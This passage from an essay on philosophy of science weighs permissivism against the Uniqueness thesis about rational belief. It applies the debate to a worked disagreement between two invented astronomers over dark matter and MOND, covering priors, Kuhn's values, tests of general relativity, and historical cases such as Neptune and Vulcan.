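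This argument targets extreme permissivism and leaves open whether one person may believe a claim while another suspends judgement about it. Permissivists also reject its picture of support. Schoenfield compares that picture to a dial that shows how strongly the evidence favours a claim. One dial cannot point in two directions, but on Schoenfield's view there are several dials, one for each reasonable way of weighing evidence. Support is then a three-place relation between the evidence, the claim and an epistemic standard. The evidence and the claim settle whether there is support by themselves only in special cases, such as when the evidence logically implies the claim.

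For example, the invented scientists C and D saw the same rise in a0, but C became more confident in MOND and D less confident, because they disagreed about what to expect if MOND were true. Without such an assumption, there may be no answer to whether the observation supports MOND. A defender of Uniqueness can accept all this and still insist that only one set of assumptions is rational. The three-place relation therefore blocks the argument but does not prove permissivism.

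Feldman also challenged permissivists to explain why, once the two sides have compared their starting points, each should keep their own. Each seems to need a reason to prefer it. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that the reason might be something other than evidence, such as the person's goals. Or a standard may need no such reason, because it is the point of view from which a person judges reasons. Schoenfield adds that defenders of Uniqueness have the same difficulty, because they cannot show that their way of weighing evidence is the right one without relying on it.

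That is a good answer for very basic standards, such as how far to trust past experience, but a poor defence of A's 60 percent or B's 2 percent. Whether feedback ties dark matter to visible matter is a question about galaxies, and anyone with a firm opinion on it should be able to give reasons other than "this is how I weigh evidence".

### White's belief-inducing pills

In White's best-known argument, one pill makes a person believe a claim and another makes them believe its denial. Someone with no evidence either way takes one of the pills at random and ends up believing the claim. If they remember how they got the belief, they must admit it is as likely to be false as true, so they cannot sensibly keep it.

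Suppose a permissivist examines some evidence, thinks it makes both belief and disbelief rational, and ends up believing. White argues that something other than the evidence must have decided between the two, so the person has no reason to think their belief is more likely to be true than its denial. If White is right, permissivism allows people to believe something while admitting that its denial is just as likely.

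Schoenfield replies that the choice does not look arbitrary to the person making it. Having an epistemic standard partly means expecting it to lead to true beliefs. A pill that changed only the person's belief might leave them with one that conflicts with their standard. A pill that also changed their standard would replace it with one they now think is less reliable. Either way, they have reason to refuse the pill and examine the evidence.

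Schoenfield's reply has the awkward consequence that A can regard B's opinion as rational but less likely to be true, although both have the same evidence. Christensen's *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity* points out that this is possible only if one of them has a way of forming accurate beliefs beyond responding rationally to the evidence. It is hard to see what A's could be. If A understands feedback better than B does, then A has an advantage in evidence or skill, and the two are not equally well placed. Without such an advantage, A's greater trust in A's own standard looks like favouritism.

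Smith adds that if rational people must always believe their own standard is the most reliable, they can never rationally come to doubt it. Yet people can be wrong about which standards are reliable, as they can about anything else.

Christensen describes a joke theory, the "Epistemic Hippie" view, on which a belief is rational as long as it causes no bad feelings. Almost any disagreement could then be rational, but the fact that a belief was rational would give nobody a reason to expect it to be true. Serious permissivists do not hold such a view, but they need to explain why rational credences should tend to be more accurate than irrational ones. Schoenfield (2019) discusses this challenge in *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality*.

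Titelbaum and Kopec's answer does not require people to favour their own standards. They argue that several standards could differ in detail and all be reliable. White had imagined a student who would come to believe a claim if taught one set of standards at MIT, but deny it if taught another at Berkeley. It seems wrong for a belief to depend on where someone went to graduate school. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that chance also affects which evidence people have. White once learned the year of Hume's birth by opening a book at random, and saw nothing wrong with believing it. Chance is harmless there because books are usually right about such things, and it would be just as harmless for chance to decide which standard someone learns if most of the available standards were reliable.

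Their reason for thinking that most standards are reliable works best for everyday matters, where natural selection and culture have probably removed bad habits of thought. They accept that until quite recently the evidence about the microscopic world was badly misleading, even for people who reasoned perfectly. Gravity at accelerations below a0 is just as remote from everyday life, so astronomers cannot assume that every standard their colleagues use is reliable about it.

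### The Reasoning Room

Titelbaum and Kopec's main example is the Reasoning Room. Ten people with the same evidence consider a series of hypotheses, and each person reasons about the evidence differently. For each hypothesis, nine people reach the correct conclusion and one reaches the opposite. Nobody can predict who the dissenter will be, but in the long run each person dissents a tenth of the time. Each is therefore right 90 percent of the time, and they all know this record.

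Before anyone reveals an answer, it seems reasonable for each person to believe their own conclusion, even though they know that someone in the room has just reached the opposite one by an equally reliable method. If all ten are rational, this is an acknowledged permissive case. The case also answers White's comparison with the pills. A random pill would give a person a 50 percent chance of a true belief, whereas reasoning gives them a 90 percent chance. Which method a person uses may be a matter of luck, but they can trust it without thinking it better than the others.

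The situation changes when they announce the vote. Suppose you rejected a hypothesis and the other nine people accepted it. If the hypothesis is true, there was a 10 percent chance that you would be the only one to reject it. If it is false, there was no chance that nine people would accept it, because the majority is never wrong. Your credence in the hypothesis must therefore rise from 0.1 to 1. You can still say that your first opinion was rational, since it came from a method that is right nine times out of ten. But you can't keep it, because all ten of you now have evidence that permits only one answer.

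This result depends on the majority's perfect record. If the majority were right in only 80 percent of rounds, each person would be right 74 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A dissenter who learned the vote should then lower their credence in their own answer from 0.74 to 0.20, rather than to zero. Without some record of how often the majority is right, the dissenter could not calculate an exact figure from the vote. Astronomers have no such record for theories of the mass discrepancy, so they cannot treat a survey of physicists like a vote in the Reasoning Room.

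A defender of Uniqueness can also deny that the ten people have the same evidence. Each person knows which conclusion their own reasoning led to, and the others lack that information. Titelbaum and Kopec object that this would let people create support for a belief by making a mistake. If the original evidence counted against the hypothesis, a person who wrongly judged that it counted in favour would gain evidence for the hypothesis from that judgement.

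But Christensen points out that a thermometer need not be rational for its readings to give us reason to change our minds about the temperature. When a reliable thermometer happens to be wrong, its reading is still evidence, though misleading. In the same way, a person's conclusion can be evidence if they know their conclusions are right 90 percent of the time. An outsider who knew the record and heard only that person's answer should also have a credence of 0.9 in it. Uniqueness can explain why the ten people may differ, so the Reasoning Room does not refute it.

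Titelbaum and Kopec are more convincing when they argue that this defence makes Uniqueness less interesting. If each scientist's own reasoning counts as evidence, scientists with identical data will have different evidence as soon as they start reasoning about the data. Uniqueness would then no longer support the attractive idea that rational scientists with the same data should agree.

The room also sets a demanding standard for real disputes, because the competing methods must be about equally reliable. Titelbaum and Kopec compare it to groups of climate scientists who use different methods on roughly the same data, and suppose that these groups might be about equally reliable. The groups that study wide binaries also use different methods, but their competence doesn't make those methods equally good. In Boufourou's simulations, some methods produced larger false signals than others.

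### The switching objection

If the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, it may seem that a person could switch between them at will. But it would be absurd to do so and say each time, as White imagines, "I am relieved to find that my resulting opinion is true".

The objection can also be made about credences. Two astronomers have the same evidence, but the first has a credence of 0.6 in MOND and the second 0.5. According to the permissivist, both are rational. A new observation is 1.5 times as probable if MOND is true as if it is false, so their credences should rise to 0.69 and 0.6. But the first astronomer might decide to stay at 0.6, since the second is now at 0.6 and is rational. The first would then have ignored evidence for MOND, and permissivism would apparently allow this.

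Jackson and LaFore answer by distinguishing what the evidence leaves open from what a person's whole situation leaves open. A permissivist need only claim that the evidence alone sometimes fails to determine a single rational attitude. There may still be only one rational attitude for a person with particular auxiliary assumptions and epistemic standards. The astronomer who started at 0.6 has to move to 0.69 because the new evidence requires it of someone with that starting point. Similarly, A's starting odds and opinion about feedback lead to a credence of 0.87, so A cannot rationally switch to B's 0.04, even temporarily and even if 0.04 is rational for B.

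According to a stronger form of permissivism, even the whole situation sometimes leaves more than one attitude open. Jackson and LaFore point out that permissivists are committed to this stronger form if they also think that only evidence can affect what a person ought to believe. These permissivists need a different answer to the objection. They could say that switching between attitudes is merely impractical, like repeatedly changing spoons while eating cereal when both spoons are equally good.

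Jackson and LaFore's distinction explains why people must not switch beliefs while their assumptions stay the same, but not why they must not switch assumptions. According to Titelbaum and Kopec, some philosophers doubt that rationality requires people to stay consistent over time when the evidence permits more than one attitude. A permissivist therefore has to add that people need a reason to change their standards or assumptions. That is plausible in science, where colleagues would be right to object if A's credence in a close tie fell from 60 percent to 2 percent overnight without a new simulation or argument.

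### Caring more about truth or about error

William James observed in the nineteenth century that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these goals conflict. Someone could avoid all errors by believing nothing, but would then miss every truth. Thomas Kelly has suggested that reasonable people can weigh these goals differently and so respond differently to the same evidence. Horowitz gives an example based on Kelly's in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*. Two people have the same evidence about an election. The one who cares more about believing truths has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, while the one who cares more about avoiding error has a credence of 0.6.

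Horowitz argues that the idea does not work for credences if one measures accuracy in the usual way. A common measure gives a credence c a penalty of (1 − c)² if the claim is true and c² if it is false. For someone who thinks the claim has a probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The expected penalty is smallest when the credence c equals p. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a credence of 0.7 and 0.22 for either 0.6 or 0.8. Other standard measures have larger penalties for confident mistakes, but a credence equal to p still gets the best expected score. Two people can therefore care about errors to different degrees and still have no reason to adopt different credences.

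One could instead multiply the penalty by some factor when the claim is false. With a factor of about 1.56, someone who started at 0.7 would expect the lowest penalty at 0.6. After moving to 0.6, they would expect it at 0.49, and then at 0.38. No credence between 0 and 1 would be stable. Most philosophers who use these measures reject such rules, because a rational person should not expect another credence to be more accurate than their own.

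Kelly's idea works better for belief. Suppose a true belief gains 1 unit, a false belief loses L units and suspending judgement gains nothing. Believing a claim with credence c then has a positive expected value if c is greater than L/(1 + L). If L is 4, a person should believe a claim when their credence is above 0.8. If L is 9, the threshold is 0.9. Two astronomers could then both have a credence of 0.87 in dark matter, but one could believe in it while the other suspends judgement because she is more worried about being wrong.

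They could not differ any further than that. If a false belief is at least as bad as a true one is good, nobody should disbelieve a claim that they think is 87 percent likely. In this model, different attitudes to error support moderate permissivism about belief, but they cannot explain how A and B could both be rational.

### Why call beliefs rational?

Dogramaci and Horowitz defend Uniqueness by asking why people call beliefs rational or irrational. As Smith reports it, they answer that this practice encourages people to form beliefs reliably, so that others can trust what they say. An astronomer who cannot check every calculation can rely on colleagues who use the same good rules. The practice works best if there is only one set of rational rules, because if there were several, a person could be rational and still use rules that others had no reason to trust.

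Smith raises three problems. Even if a practice would work best under Uniqueness, that does not show that Uniqueness is true, since the practice may not work as well as it could. People may also call beliefs rational for other purposes, such as persuading others. And a community that uses a variety of methods may do better than one that relies on a single set of rules, since those rules might be unreliable.

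The last point is weaker than it looks when applied to science. Research communities benefit from variety, but scientists can pursue different hypotheses without disagreeing about how likely each one is. Variety in the methods people use to form beliefs is a better example, because it makes a mistake in one method less likely to mislead everyone.

In an abstract for a talk, *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, Schoenfield suggests that, on some views, the dispute is close to merely verbal. Two philosophers might agree that A and B both reasoned competently, and that at most one of them has the credence the evidence best supports, yet disagree about whether to call both "rational". For someone judging a scientific dispute, those two points of agreement would matter more than whether the word "rational" applies to both.

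### Permissive cases that participants cannot recognise

Many objections to permissivism concern people who know that the evidence permits another answer. Smith describes two people who apply different but equally reliable methods perfectly to the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Once they tell each other, neither has any reason to think that their own method was the one that succeeded this time, so it seems that both should suspend judgement.

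Unacknowledged permissivism accepts this result. It holds that the same evidence can make different attitudes rational for different people, but only while they do not recognise that the other attitude is rational too. The view avoids the problem of the pills, which arises only for someone who thinks the opposite belief would have been just as rational. It also avoids an argument by Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, which Smith summarises as claiming that people who knowingly adopt a credence at the edge of the permitted range end up with inconsistent commitments.

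White objected that the view undermines itself, because nobody could ever rationally identify a permissive case. Smith, who defends unacknowledged permissivism, replies that someone with different evidence can identify one, even though the people involved cannot. For example, a historian could conclude that two astronomers in the 1980s were both rational, although neither astronomer could have thought this at the time without changing their mind.

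This makes the view useful to an outsider judging a disagreement, who may be able to say that both sides are reasonable even if neither side can say the same of the other. It helps the scientists themselves less, because A and B could keep their opinions only by thinking that the other had made a mistake, and each would need some reason to think so. Unacknowledged permissivism may also be too strict, since people in the Reasoning Room seem able to keep their beliefs while knowing that someone rationally disagrees, at least until the vote. The view is most convincing when people know exactly who disagrees with them and have no reason to think that person less reliable.

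### What each position implies for scientists A and B

| Position | Can A (0.87) and B (0.04) both be rational? |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness about credence | No. At most one is rational, and perhaps neither. |
| Uniqueness with allowance for approximation | No. The two credences are too far apart. |
| Moderate permissivism about belief | No, if A believes in dark matter and B disbelieves in it. One of them could be rational while a third person suspended judgement. |
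| Extreme interpersonal permissivism | Yes, if each one's standards and assumptions are reasonable. |
| Unacknowledged permissivism | Possibly, but not if either recognises that the other is rational. |
| Extreme subjective Bayesianism | Yes, as long as each follows the rules of probability. |

The last position, which Titelbaum has defended, places no limits on starting credences except the rules of probability. Someone could therefore start with odds of a billion to one for either theory. That is too permissive to be of much use in judging whether a scientific disagreement is reasonable.

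Under Uniqueness, A and B could both be wrong. If the only rational starting odds were 6 to 1 for dark matter, and the only rational likelihood under dark matter were 0.1, the rational credence after learning of the relation would be 0.40, and both A and B would be badly wrong. Nobody has a method for calculating those unique starting odds, so a defender of Uniqueness may conclude that at least one of them is irrational but be unable to say which.

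None of the arguments for Uniqueness rules out every form of permissivism, and it is hard to believe that evidence about galaxies could fix a credence in dark matter to two decimal places. So there is a fairly good case for allowing some freedom in the starting odds. But the replies to White and Christensen work best when the rival standards are about equally reliable, and nobody has shown that standards are equally reliable when they lead to credences as far apart as 0.87 and 0.04.

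Suppose starting odds of 20 to 1 and 2 to 1 are both reasonable, but the evidence about feedback supports only one likelihood. If that likelihood is A's 0.3, A and B would still lean towards different theories, and both could be reasonable, but B would no longer be nearly certain that dark matter is the wrong explanation. If it is B's 0.02, both would favour modified gravity. To defend their full original disagreement, a permissivist would also have to show that existing evidence about galaxy formation makes both A's 60 percent and B's 2 percent reasonable.

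## Test whether the background assumptions are reasonable

Hardly any permissivist accepts every starting point, as Suppes's example of the grapes illustrated, but philosophers disagree about which ones are reasonable. Their standards range from logic alone to rules for how a whole scientific community should argue. A useful standard should help us judge scientist A's starting odds of 20 to 1 for dark matter and scientist B's of 2 to 1.

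### Coherence alone

Subjective Bayesians hold that credences need only be coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with a bet. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 that dark matter exists and 0.30 that it does not. If credences set fair prices, this person will pay $75 for a ticket that wins $100 if dark matter exists, and $30 for one that wins $100 if it does not. Together the tickets cost $105 and return $100, whether or not dark matter exists.

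A person who hates gambling might refuse the tickets, so some Bayesians argue from accuracy instead. With the squared penalties described earlier, credences of 0.75 and 0.30 have a total penalty of 0.1525 if dark matter exists and 1.0525 if it does not. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275, which add up to 1, have slightly lower penalties in both cases, 0.1513 and 1.0513.

Coherence still allows some very strange opinions. Someone could see a hundred black ravens and become less confident that the next one will be black without breaking any rule of probability. Some subjective Bayesians reply that logic doesn't determine which premises people should start from either. That is true, but people also criticise premises, and they need something besides logic to do it.

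### Symmetry rules

Objective Bayesians add that credences should be free from bias. Their best-known rule is the principle of indifference, which gives two possibilities equal credence if the evidence supports neither more than the other. Each face of a die that looks symmetrical, for example, gets a credence of 1/6.

The rule works less well for theories, because the answer depends on how one lists them. If the list is dark matter and modified gravity, each gets a probability of 1/2. If dark matter is split into WIMPs, axions and primordial black holes, each of the four possibilities gets 1/4, so dark matter gets 3/4 in total. If dark matter is instead kept as one hypothesis and the alternative is split into changes to gravity and changes to inertia, dark matter gets only 1/3. The choice of list affects the conclusion even if everyone uses scientist A's likelihoods for the radial acceleration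 relation.

| Possibilities listed | Credence in dark matter before the relation | Credence after it |
|---|---|---|
| Dark matter; modified gravity | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| WIMPs; axions; primordial black holes; modified gravity | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Dark matter; modified gravity; modified inertia | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The same difficulty arises with quantities. If we know only that a square's sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long, equal credence for equal ranges of length gives a 1/3 chance that they are under 2 centimetres, while equal credence for equal ranges of area gives 1/5. Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes looked for an answer that would stay the same after a change of units or coordinates. This approach spreads credence evenly over ratios, so the range from 1 to 2 centimetres gets the same credence as the range from 2 to 4, and the answer is 1/2. It doesn't extend to a list of theories, because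 the list has no scale on which to measure ratios.

Roger White, who defended Uniqueness, also defended the principle of indifference. White argued that when two lists of possibilities give conflicting answers, at least one list must contain possibilities that the evidence does not support equally. Someone who thinks that WIMPs, axions, primordial black holes and modified gravity have equal support has already concluded that dark matter has more support than modified gravity. One could instead divide credence equally between dark matter and modified gravity, then give each of the three dark matter candidates 1/6. White's reply may rescue the principle, but the principle does not help a scientist judge which possibilities have equal support. It is also of little use once the evidence favours one side, as both A and B think it does.

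### Kuhn's five values

Scientists usually defend a starting point by pointing to good features of a theory, and rarely by counting possibilities. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five features that all scientists value: accuracy, consistency (with itself and with other accepted theories), broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). He argued that scientists can share all five values and still choose different theories, because the values are imprecise and often conflict.

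Chemists once had to choose between the oxygen theory of burning and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory explained why materials changed weight in reactions. The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Each theory fit some facts better than the other did, so chemists had to decide which facts mattered more.

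Whether Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy or Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy was simpler depended on how simplicity was measured. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but to explain the general pattern of the planets' motions, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which explained falling stones by assuming that the Earth stood still at the centre.

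Duerr and Wolf apply the values to MOND. They rate it highly for its accuracy and successful predictions within galaxies, but low for scope and simplicity. They think MOND would probably beat Newton's theory under any reasonable weighting. But its real rival is general relativity, and they argue that only a "strongly biased premium on accuracy within MOND's domain" could make MOND the better choice.

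Some invented marks out of ten show how much extra weight accuracy about galaxies would need for MOND to score higher overall. Suppose MOND gets 9 for accuracy about galaxies and ΛCDM gets 5, while on everything else MOND averages 3 and ΛCDM averages 8. MOND then scores higher only if accuracy about galaxies has more than about 56 percent of the total weight. But a MOND supporter might dispute the marks too. If the averages on everything else were 5 for MOND and 6 for ΛCDM, a weight just over 20 percent would be enough.

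The marks for simplicity are open to dispute. Duerr and Wolf compare equations, and those of MOND's relativistic versions are far more complicated than Einstein's. They leave out the complexity of dark matter because general relativity is a theory of gravity and includes little about matter. Someone who measures simplicity by how many kinds of thing a theory requires could reasonably prefer a theory without a new kind of matter.

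When scientists give different weights to criteria such as simplicity, the difference is not necessarily a matter of taste. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling these criteria "values", because people can legitimately hold opposite values, whereas if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. Whether simpler theories are more often true is a question of fact, so an astronomer who gives simplicity a lot of weight should have some reason to think it has been a good guide to truth in similar cases.

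Helen Longino, who argued that data become evidence only through background assumptions, doubts that Kuhn's values all lead to truth regardless of context. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), she compares them with a list drawn from feminist writing on science. Both lists include accuracy, but the feminist list includes novelty where Kuhn's includes agreement with accepted theories. People who suspect that accepted theories share a mistake have a reason to want something new. Novelty favors MOND, while agreement with accepted theories counts against it, so a scientist who appeals to either value should explain why it is a good guide in this dispute.

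### Longino's norms for open criticism

Longino sets out four norms that a scientific community should meet if its shared assumptions are to be more than shared prejudice. It needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members must respond to criticism, so that their beliefs change over time. It needs public standards for judging theories and objections. Its members must also have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement doesn't come from political or economic power or from excluding dissenters.

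The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) describes equal authority as "tempered" equality, because people can lose their standing if they fail to engage with criticism or respond to it. By this standard, astronomers should not dismiss MOND for having few supporters, but they may stop listening to a supporter who never answers objections.

The dispute over dark matter partly meets these norms. Milgrom's ideas were published despite a hostile referee, he answered early critics such as Salpeter and Tremaine, and the groups studying wide binaries publish detailed criticisms of one another. It is harder to tell whether most cosmologists take MOND's successes in galaxies as seriously as they would if the idea had come from their own side.

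Eigi (2019), in *How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity*, discusses the philosopher Anna Leuschner's objection that a community needs good standards to decide whose views are relevant, but on Longino's account it needs a suitably diverse community to arrive at good standards. Eigi replies that people can share norms without first agreeing on a list of them, as long as they treat one another's claims as relevant and accept a duty to answer them. Supporters of dark matter and MOND can do that while disagreeing about how much a theory's scope matters.

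Open criticism can reveal a bad assumption, but a community could meet all four norms and still share a false belief. The norms also don't specify what odds a scientist should start with.

| Standard | Something it rules out | Result for starting odds of 20 to 1 and 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence alone | Credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial | Allows both |
| Symmetry rules | Favouring one possibility when the evidence favours none | Depends on how one lists the possibilities |
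| Kuhn's values | Preferring a theory that does worse on all five | Allows both if reasonable weights lead to them |
| Longino's norms | Protecting an assumption from criticism | Sets no odds, but A and B must answer their critics |

Judging whether A's or B's odds are reasonable by any of these standards requires looking at the astronomy. The two assumptions that matter most are that general relativity holds in galaxies and that unseen mass is usually the right explanation when something moves unexpectedly.

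### How far tests of general relativity reach

The Earth's acceleration towards the Sun is about 50 million times a0, and Neptune's is about 55,000 times a0. Using Newton's law for the gas at 30 kiloparsecs in the large spiral galaxy from the earlier example means extending it to accelerations about 700,000 times smaller than Neptune's. General relativity reduces to Newton's law here because gravity is weak and speeds are low.

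The Earth's orbit also doesn't show which law holds at low accelerations. At the Earth's acceleration, the curve that McGaugh and colleagues fitted to galaxies differs from Newton's law by a fraction of about e⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, which no instrument could detect. A MOND-like law with that curve and Newton's law make the observed orbit equally probable, so the Bayes factor is 1. Centuries of successful predictions for the planets can therefore raise confidence in Newton's law without making MOND less probable relative to it.

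The case for trusting general relativity in galaxies therefore depends largely on priors. Duerr and Wolf concede that nobody has tested the theory thoroughly at low accelerations. They say confidence there comes from extrapolating from its success under many other conditions, and from the lack of any theoretical reason to expect it to fail. The argument is sensible because a law that has held over a huge range will more often continue to hold just beyond it than break down, but it is not conclusive. Chae, Lee and colleagues point out that Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism seemed perfect in classical physics and still turned out to have limits.

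How far one has to extend the theory also depends on what would make it fail. Baker, Psaltis and Skordis (2014), in *Linking Tests of Gravity On All Scales*, compare gravitational fields by two quantities. At a distance r from a mass M, with c the speed of light, these are

potential = GM/(rc²)

curvature = √48 GM/(r³c²)

Potential measures how deep a body sits in a gravitational field, and curvature measures how strongly the field bends spacetime. The figures below use visible matter only.

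| Location | Potential | Acceleration (in units of a0) | Curvature (per square metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface of the Sun | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10¹² | 3 × 10⁻²³ |
| Earth's orbit | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Neptune's orbit | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁴ | 1 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Gas 30 kiloparsecs from the galaxy's centre | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |

The gas has a gravitational potential between those at the Earth's orbit and the Sun's surface, a range in which physicists have tested gravity very well. But its acceleration and the curvature there are far outside anything in the solar system. The relevant quantity is acceleration in MOND, curvature in f(R) theories, and density or distance in other proposals. So an astronomer who says that solar-system tests cover galaxies is assuming that neither acceleration nor curvature matters, which is part of what MOND's supporters dispute.

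Other tests add less than their number suggests. Binary pulsars (pairs of stars in which at least one is a dense, rapidly spinning remnant) and gravitational waves involve stronger gravity or rapidly changing fields. They can eliminate particular rivals, as gravitational waves eliminated the original TeVeS, but they don't test how bodies move at accelerations below a0. According to *Testing and Emulating Modified Gravity on Cosmological Scales* (2020), physicists have tested gravity well in the solar system and in binary pulsars, but have not yet explored low curvatures. Observations of galaxies and the wider universe reach these conditions, but they face the dark matter double bind. *Modified theories of gravity at different curvature scales* (2025) notes that cosmologists typically use them to infer dark matter, not to test the theory.

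MOND can be tested within the solar system, despite the high accelerations there, because it predicts that the Galaxy distorts the Sun's gravity and so affects Saturn's orbit. *Constraints on MOND theory from radio tracking data of the Cassini spacecraft* (Hees, Folkner and colleagues, 2014) used nine years of measurements to estimate this distortion at (3 ± 3) × 10⁻²⁷ per second squared, which is consistent with zero. At Saturn's distance, a distortion of 3 × 10⁻²⁷ would produce an extra acceleration of only a few times 10⁻¹⁵ metres per second squared, less than a ten-thousandth of a0. The result is strong evidence against many versions of MOND, but not against those with a sharp enough change from Newton's law to Milgrom's rule.

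Wide binaries could replace much of this guesswork with a direct test, since Cookson and colleagues' sample covers accelerations from 200 times a0 down to a tenth of a0. Until the groups studying wide binaries agree, it is reasonable to treat general relativity as the default in galaxies, but evidence from the solar system alone can't justify near certainty that it holds there.

### Neptune and Vulcan

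Astronomers have used unseen mass to explain unexpected motions before. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed that Newton's law of gravity was correct and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune on his first night of searching, within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

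Le Verrier later tried the same approach with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but not about 43 arcseconds of it per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit caused the rest. Astronomers searched there for a planet, which they called Vulcan. Several thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting.

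Einstein explained the movement in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. In general relativity, the closest point advances on each orbit by an angle, in radians, of

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the Sun's mass, a is the orbit's average radius and e measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.104 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

Another attempt to change the law of gravity had already failed. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This also gives Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds a century. But the same exponent would have turned the Moon's orbit by nearly 140 extra arcseconds a century, and better calculations of the Moon's motion ruled that out. So even when unseen mass is the wrong explanation, the first new formula that fits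 may be wrong too. Duerr and Wolf call Hall's law a "desperate reaction to an anomaly" and compare MOND's place in physics to it.

With one success and one failure, the record supports only a weak prior. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success next time as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), assuming every success rate was equally likely at first. Here that gives 2/4, or 0.5, with a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies between 0.09 and 0.91. B's starting credence of 0.67 is well inside that range, but A's 0.95 is outside it.

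As with the list of dark matter candidates, the estimate depends on what one decides to count. In 1844 Friedrich Bessel inferred from the wobble of the star Sirius that it had an unseen companion, and an observer saw it in 1862. Including Sirius raises the estimate to 0.6. Including the many planets astronomers have discovered from the wobble of their stars would raise it almost to 1, but nobody seriously doubted the law of gravity in those cases.

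Neptune and Vulcan were supposed to be ordinary bodies that reflected sunlight, so a telescope could confirm or refute their existence, but dark matter particles may affect ordinary matter only through gravity. Failed searches are therefore weaker evidence against dark matter than they were against Vulcan, and a discovery as clear as Neptune's may never come.

A can still defend starting odds of 20 to 1, but only with evidence from outside this record. If A begins at even odds, that evidence needs a combined Bayes factor of about 20. The limit on ordinary matter inferred from the first minutes after the Big Bang, together with the pattern in the microwave background, might provide it. Neither depends on galaxy rotation, although cosmologists use general relativity to interpret both. B's odds of 2 to 1 imply that the same evidence has a Bayes factor of only 2, which B must also justify. B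 could point out that at least one relativistic version of MOND can reproduce the main pattern in the microwave background.

An assumption can be reasonable and still turn out to be false. Le Verrier had good grounds for expecting a planet near Mercury in 1859, because the same reasoning had led to the discovery of Neptune 13 years earlier, and observers could check the prediction. Remaining confident after decades of failed searches would have been less reasonable.

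### Conditions for a reasonable assumption

A background assumption should meet four conditions.

- It should be coherent with the scientist's other credences. If an astronomer's credences in all the possible kinds of dark matter add up to 0.8, and no two kinds can both be real, the astronomer can't have a credence of 0.95 in dark matter.
- It should have support that is independent of the disputed data. A's 60 percent credence in a close tie between dark and visible matter should come from simulations that nobody adjusted to reproduce the radial acceleration relation. B's 2 percent should not come from being impressed by how well MOND fits that relation, since B would then be counting the same evidence twice.
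- The scientist should apply it to both sides. Duerr and Wolf defend giving galaxies less weight because the physics of gas and star formation is so complicated. Anyone who accepts this should also give less weight to ΛCDM's successes that depend on the same physics, such as the simulated galaxies that match the baryonic Tully-Fisher relation.
- It should be open to criticism. A scientist who trusts Newton's law below a0 should be able to say what result from wide binaries would weaken that trust, and a MOND supporter should be able to say what result would count against MOND.

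## Look for assumptions changed to save a theory

Even a scientist who starts from reasonable assumptions can defend a theory badly, by changing an assumption every time a prediction fails. This is always possible because a failed prediction never shows which premise was false (Duhem's problem). But some such changes are good science. Le Verrier kept Newton's law by assuming that an unknown planet lay beyond Uranus, and astronomers then found Neptune.

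### When a repair is legitimate

An assumption is ad hoc if its only support is that it rescues a theory from a failure. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell such assumptions from useful ones. Supporters of a research programme have a "hard core" of claims that they refuse to give up and that they protect by adjusting auxiliary hypotheses. Lakatos accepted this as long as the adjusted programme kept predicting new facts and observers confirmed some of them. A programme degenerates when its adjustments only explain facts already known. The astrophysicist David Merritt (2021), in *Cosmological realism*, applies the idea to ΛCDM. Einstein's theory of gravity belongs to its hard core, and the hypotheses about dark matter and dark energy protect that theory.

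The hypothesis that Neptune existed easily passes Lakatos's test. The Vulcan hypothesis was also a legitimate repair in 1859, because observers could look for the planet, and it failed only when they could not find it. It would have been ad hoc if it had proposed a planet that no telescope could ever detect.

Changing an assumption to save a theory can also be legitimate even if it makes no new prediction, as long as there is already evidence for the change. For example, an astronomer can reasonably attribute a galaxy's odd internal speeds to the pull of a neighbour if images show the neighbour distorting the galaxy.

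### What flexibility costs

Probability theory explains why adjustable theories deserve less credit for fitting the data. A theory that could have fitted many different observations must divide its probability among them, so it assigns little to any one.

Suppose a rigid theory gives a probability of 0.9 that the gas in a certain galaxy moves at between 170 and 190 kilometres per second, with the other 0.1 spread evenly over the rest of the range from 100 to 300. A flexible theory can fit any speed in that range by adjusting the galaxy's halo. It makes all of these speeds equally likely, so it gives the interval from 170 to 190 a probability of only 0.1. If the measured speed is 180, both theories fit, but the Bayes factor is 9 in favour of the rigid one. If the speed is 230, the factor is 9 in favour of the flexible one.

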